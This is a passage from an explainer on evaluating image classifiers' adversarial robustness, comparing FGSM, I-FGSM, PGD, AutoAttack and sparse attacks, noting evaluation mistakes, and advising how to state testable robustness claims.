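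Lack of expertise is becoming a weaker excuse for such shortcuts. In Eniolade's tests, the AI models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each carried out the whole audit correctly in all 18 runs, coding the attacks from a written description. An agent that can do this for FGSM could presumably also repeat the gradient step, as I-FGSM does.

Stronger attacks can also fail through simple mistakes. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues included part of their training loss in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. This worked against the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was. Hummel and colleagues tested a defence that reduces each image to 16 grey levels, and accuracy on PGD images made against the undefended network rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. They rightly present this only as an illustration, because Athalye and colleagues had already defeated this kind of defence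 by computing the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged.

### What each attack can contribute

FGSM can quickly show that a classifier is weak, and it can expose a faulty PGD attack. If FGSM succeeds on images where PGD fails, the evaluator should count those images as successful attacks and then find out why PGD failed on them. FGSM's result should not be the final figure for robust accuracy.

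An evaluator can report the main L∞ accuracy from I-FGSM or PGD if they have also tried more steps, other step sizes, restarts and a logit-based loss, and none of these lowers accuracy much. PGD is the better choice because it can be restarted from different random points. A published defence should be tested with at least AutoAttack, and a defence with random or non-differentiable parts also needs an attack designed for it.

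A sparse attack tests robustness to a different set of changes than an L∞ attack does, so its result belongs beside the L∞ result, with its own limit stated. JSMA is now a poor choice of sparse attack because later attacks need to change far fewer pixels, and changing the size of the logits was enough to defeat JSMA-F. Sparse-RS together with a gradient-based attack such as Sparse-PGD or σ-zero is a better choice.

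Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough for others to test. For the 100 images in the earlier example, the evaluator could write that an attacker with full access to the weights can reduce accuracy to at most 45% with L∞ changes of 8/255, and to at most 30% by changing 20 pixels. The report should also give the settings of both attacks, so anyone who finds one more adversarial example can lower the figure.
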